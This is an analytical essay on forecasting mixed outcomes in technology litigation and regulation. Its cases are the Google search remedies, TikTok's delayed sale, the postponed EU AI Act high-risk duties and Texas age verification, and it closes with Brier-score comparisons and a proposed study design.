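In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and he then had to choose the remedies. According to the National Taxpayers Union, the Justice Department's November 2024 proposals included a forced sale of the Chrome browser and, if necessary, the Android operating system. Headlines focused on the proposed Chrome sale. Google proposed only limits on its deals to be the default search engine, according to Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition*.

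On 2 September 2025, Judge Mehta ended Google's exclusive deals and ordered it to share some search data with competitors, but let it keep Chrome (Kahn and Oreskovic, 2025). He also refused to make Google sell Android (Hughes Hubbard, 2025).

The two sides had published their proposals, so a fuller list of outcomes was easy to find. Manifold's *US v Google*, a small market with 17 traders, let people bet on each of eight possible remedies. The table shows the odds at one point before the ruling for the six remedies that are easiest to compare with the ruling.

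| Remedy | Odds | Did the judge order it? |
|---|---|---|
| End exclusive deals | 86% | Yes |
| Make Google offer users a choice of search engine | 76% | No |
| Set up a technical oversight committee | 50% | Yes |
| Share data with rivals | 45% | Yes, some data |
| Separate Chrome from search | 35% | No |
| Separate Android from search | 19% | No |

The six forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.44, only a little better than answering 50% to everything. The worst forecast, a 76% chance of a choice screen, scored 1.16. So the traders had the right list of options but knew little about which ones the judge would pick.

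The list may even have inflated the probability of the most dramatic remedy. Traders gave a 35% chance that Mehta would separate Chrome from search, but in another Manifold market they gave an 11% chance that a judge would order a sale of Chrome before the end of 2025. The deadline could explain part of the gap. In a third market, they gave a 17% chance that a judge would order a break-up of any kind, which should be at least as likely as one particular break-up. With so few traders, neglected prices are as good an explanation for the inconsistency as any psychological effect.

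A ruling with many parts can turn out in too many ways to write a scenario for each. Six yes-or-no remedies can combine in 64 ways. If the remedies were independent, the traders' odds would imply a 2% chance for the combination Mehta chose and less than 10% for even the most likely one. Judges don't choose remedies independently, but the calculation shows why it is more useful for a planner to forecast the two or three parts that matter to the company. A rival search engine needed odds on data sharing. Apple, which earns billions of dollars a year from Google for making it the default search engine, needed odds on a ban on payments. Mehta allowed the payments to continue, but without exclusivity.

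The outcome may not be final. In December 2025 Judge Mehta limited Google's default deals to one year, and both sides appealed in early 2026. Manifold's rules excluded appeals, so forecasts there covered only the judge's order, which may differ from what Google eventually has to do.

### TikTok after the Supreme Court

TikTok's American business was partly sold a year after the legal deadline, although the law seemed to allow only a timely sale or a ban. Congress passed the law in April 2024 and gave the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until 19 January 2025 to sell the business, with a possible extension of 90 days. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January. Three days later, on his first day in office, President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it. He extended that pause four times while his administration arranged a sale. On 22 January 2026, the American business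 passed to a joint venture in which ByteDance kept just under 20%.

A November 2024 copy of Manifold's *Will the Supreme Court deem unconstitutional the Montana statewide ban on TikTok* shows related markets that gave a 21% chance of a national ban by May 2025, a 29% chance of one by the end of 2025, and a 47% chance that courts would block enforcement. None of these markets covered a law that the courts upheld and the president ignored.

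If a law that the courts had blocked could not lead to a ban, the 47% and 21% odds left 32% for everything else, including a sale, an extension or a refusal to enforce. Forecasters could easily have named the last possibility, because Trump had promised during the campaign to save the app and had asked the Supreme Court on 27 December 2024 to pause the deadline. This is the clearest of the five cases in which forecasters failed to list the outcome, although the evidence for it was public.

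The word "banned" was also ambiguous. The law took effect on 19 January. The app went offline for less than a day and was missing from American app stores until mid-February, but most existing users carried on as before. Whether this counted as a ban depended on how strictly the word was read.

By contrast, the question of whether a court would block the TikTok law had a clear yes-or-no answer. The final forecast on Good Judgment Open gave a 2% chance of a block, and the question closed as "No". It closed four days after the Supreme Court's ruling, so the 2% may reflect the news more than a prediction. Even with a perfect forecast of the ruling, an advertiser who took "upheld" to mean that TikTok would disappear would have been wrong.

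### The EU's high-risk AI duties

Forecasters on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open asked when the EU would adopt and publish its AI Act. Those questions ended when the Act was published in July 2024. For many companies, the more expensive part came later because the Act applies in stages. Bans on a few uses began on time in February 2025, as did duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, and were due on 2 August 2026.

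In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause to the EU's AI Act. A spokesman for the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, replied the next day that there would be no pause. In November the Commission itself proposed a delay, and the European Parliament and the member states agreed to one in 2026. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Duties for high-risk AI built into products such as machinery start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

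A company that planned only for the AI Act to apply on schedule or be dropped would have left out a delay. In mid-2025, it could have added that scenario and estimated its chance from similar cases. The EU had postponed its medical device rules in 2020, its law against imports linked to deforestation in December 2024, and, in April 2025, a requirement that large companies check their suppliers. The technical standards that companies needed for the AI Act were also late. The spokesman's denial was evidence against a delay, but officials have reason to deny one until they propose it, since companies might otherwise stop preparing.

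A yes-or-no question would also have worked badly here. "Will the high-risk duties apply by August 2026?" resolves as "No" whether the duties are delayed briefly, delayed for a long time or repealed, and a company would respond differently to each. Asking experts for a range of dates, with a separate probability for "never", covers all these outcomes and distinguishes between them. Budgeting only for August 2026 amounted to giving that date a 100% probability, which gets the worst possible Brier score, 2, when the date is wrong.

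### When two options were enough

Texas requires websites with a large share of sexual material to check that visitors are adults. Traders on Manifold bet yes or no on *Will the Supreme Court strike down the Texas age verification law*. The Court upheld the requirement by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* on 27 June 2025, and the market resolved as "No". Two options were enough for website owners, who needed to know whether they had to check ages in Texas.

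The two-way question worked partly because an appeals court had already divided the law, allowing the age checks but leaving a separate requirement for health warnings about pornography blocked. Only the age checks were still in dispute when the case reached the Supreme Court. A forecaster who had asked in 2023 whether the courts would strike down "the law" would have faced a mixed outcome.

The market's rules also handled the possibility that the court would avoid a ruling better than the NetChoice question's rules did. If the justices had sent the case back without deciding it, Manifold would have cancelled the bets instead of paying out on "No". Cancelling avoids counting such an outcome as a "No", but it also leaves traders without a score for judging how likely that outcome was. A third option for "sent back or dismissed" would have let the market score those judgments.

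Even this ruling can look mixed, depending on the reader. The challengers wanted the Court to apply strict scrutiny, its most demanding test for laws that limit speech, while the appeals court had applied the most lenient one. An early forecast on Good Judgment Open put the chance of the Court applying strict scrutiny at 21%. The justices chose a test between the two. The choice made no difference to a pornography site in Texas, but it mattered a great deal to lawyers working on age checks for social media.

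The tariff case, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, was similar, since the yes-or-no contracts matched the main question and left only the consequences open. A forecast with two outcomes seems to work well when a court is considering a single requirement, the parties have fully argued the issue, and the forecast's user cares only whether the requirement stands.

### The limits of hand-picked cases

The five main cases were selected for their mixed outcomes, so they can show how forecasters miss such outcomes, but not how often they do or whether a fuller list of scenarios improves forecasts overall. Selecting cases by outcome also favors less accurate forecasters. In a hypothetical set of 100 laws that reach court, judges uphold 40, strike down 40 and give mixed rulings on 20. The table compares three forecasters, each of whom uses a single forecast for all 100 laws.

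| Forecast: upheld, mixed, struck down | Average score in the 20 mixed cases | Average score in all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 0%, 50% | 1.50 | 0.70 |
| 40%, 20%, 40% | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 0.38 | 0.78 |

Someone who studied only the mixed cases would admire the third forecaster, who always expects a mixed outcome. Over the whole set, that forecaster does worst, behind even the one who never considers a mixed result. A team could make the same mistake if it read a collection of surprising rulings and then added a heavily weighted "mixed" scenario to every plan.

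Hindsight also affects which evidence a writer chooses within each case. The Week's list and Klukowski's appeared in the same month, and a writer can use one to illustrate a failure of imagination or the other to illustrate a failure of weighting. Journalists and advocates write most published lists, while the lists that companies used to make decisions usually stay private. Nearly any ruling looks mixed when described in enough detail, as the Texas case shows.

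To sample cases fairly, researchers would decide which cases to include before anyone knows the results. They could take every federal challenge to a state technology law filed in a given year, every AI bill that reaches a floor vote, or every technology rule that an agency proposes. They would count settling, stalling and disappearing as outcomes. If 20% of all such cases had mixed outcomes, the share in a sample of 100 unrelated cases would typically be within about four percentage points of that figure. Linked lawsuits would make the estimate less precise.

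The researchers would also have to define "mixed" in advance, perhaps as any result that leaves some of the challenged duties in force and blocks others. They would need people who have not seen the forecasts to classify each case. They would collect every list and forecast published by a set date, such as the day before the hearing, rather than pick the ones that look interesting afterwards.

Researchers could use such a sample to measure the three faults separately. They could measure omission by the share of lists that left out the actual outcome, and underweighting by comparing the average probability given to mixed results with how often they happened. For the third fault, they could reread the yes-or-no questions and count those whose rules hid a mixed result.

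Researchers could begin that last count now with resolved questions on forecasting platforms. They could go through all of Good Judgment Open's questions on the Supreme Court and check whether the justices had decided the issue in each one that resolved "No". The justices had not done so in the three examples from 2024, but those were also hand-picked.

Even a fair sample would not show whether the framing causes the errors. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign forecasters to a two-way question or a fuller list of outcomes for the same pending cases.
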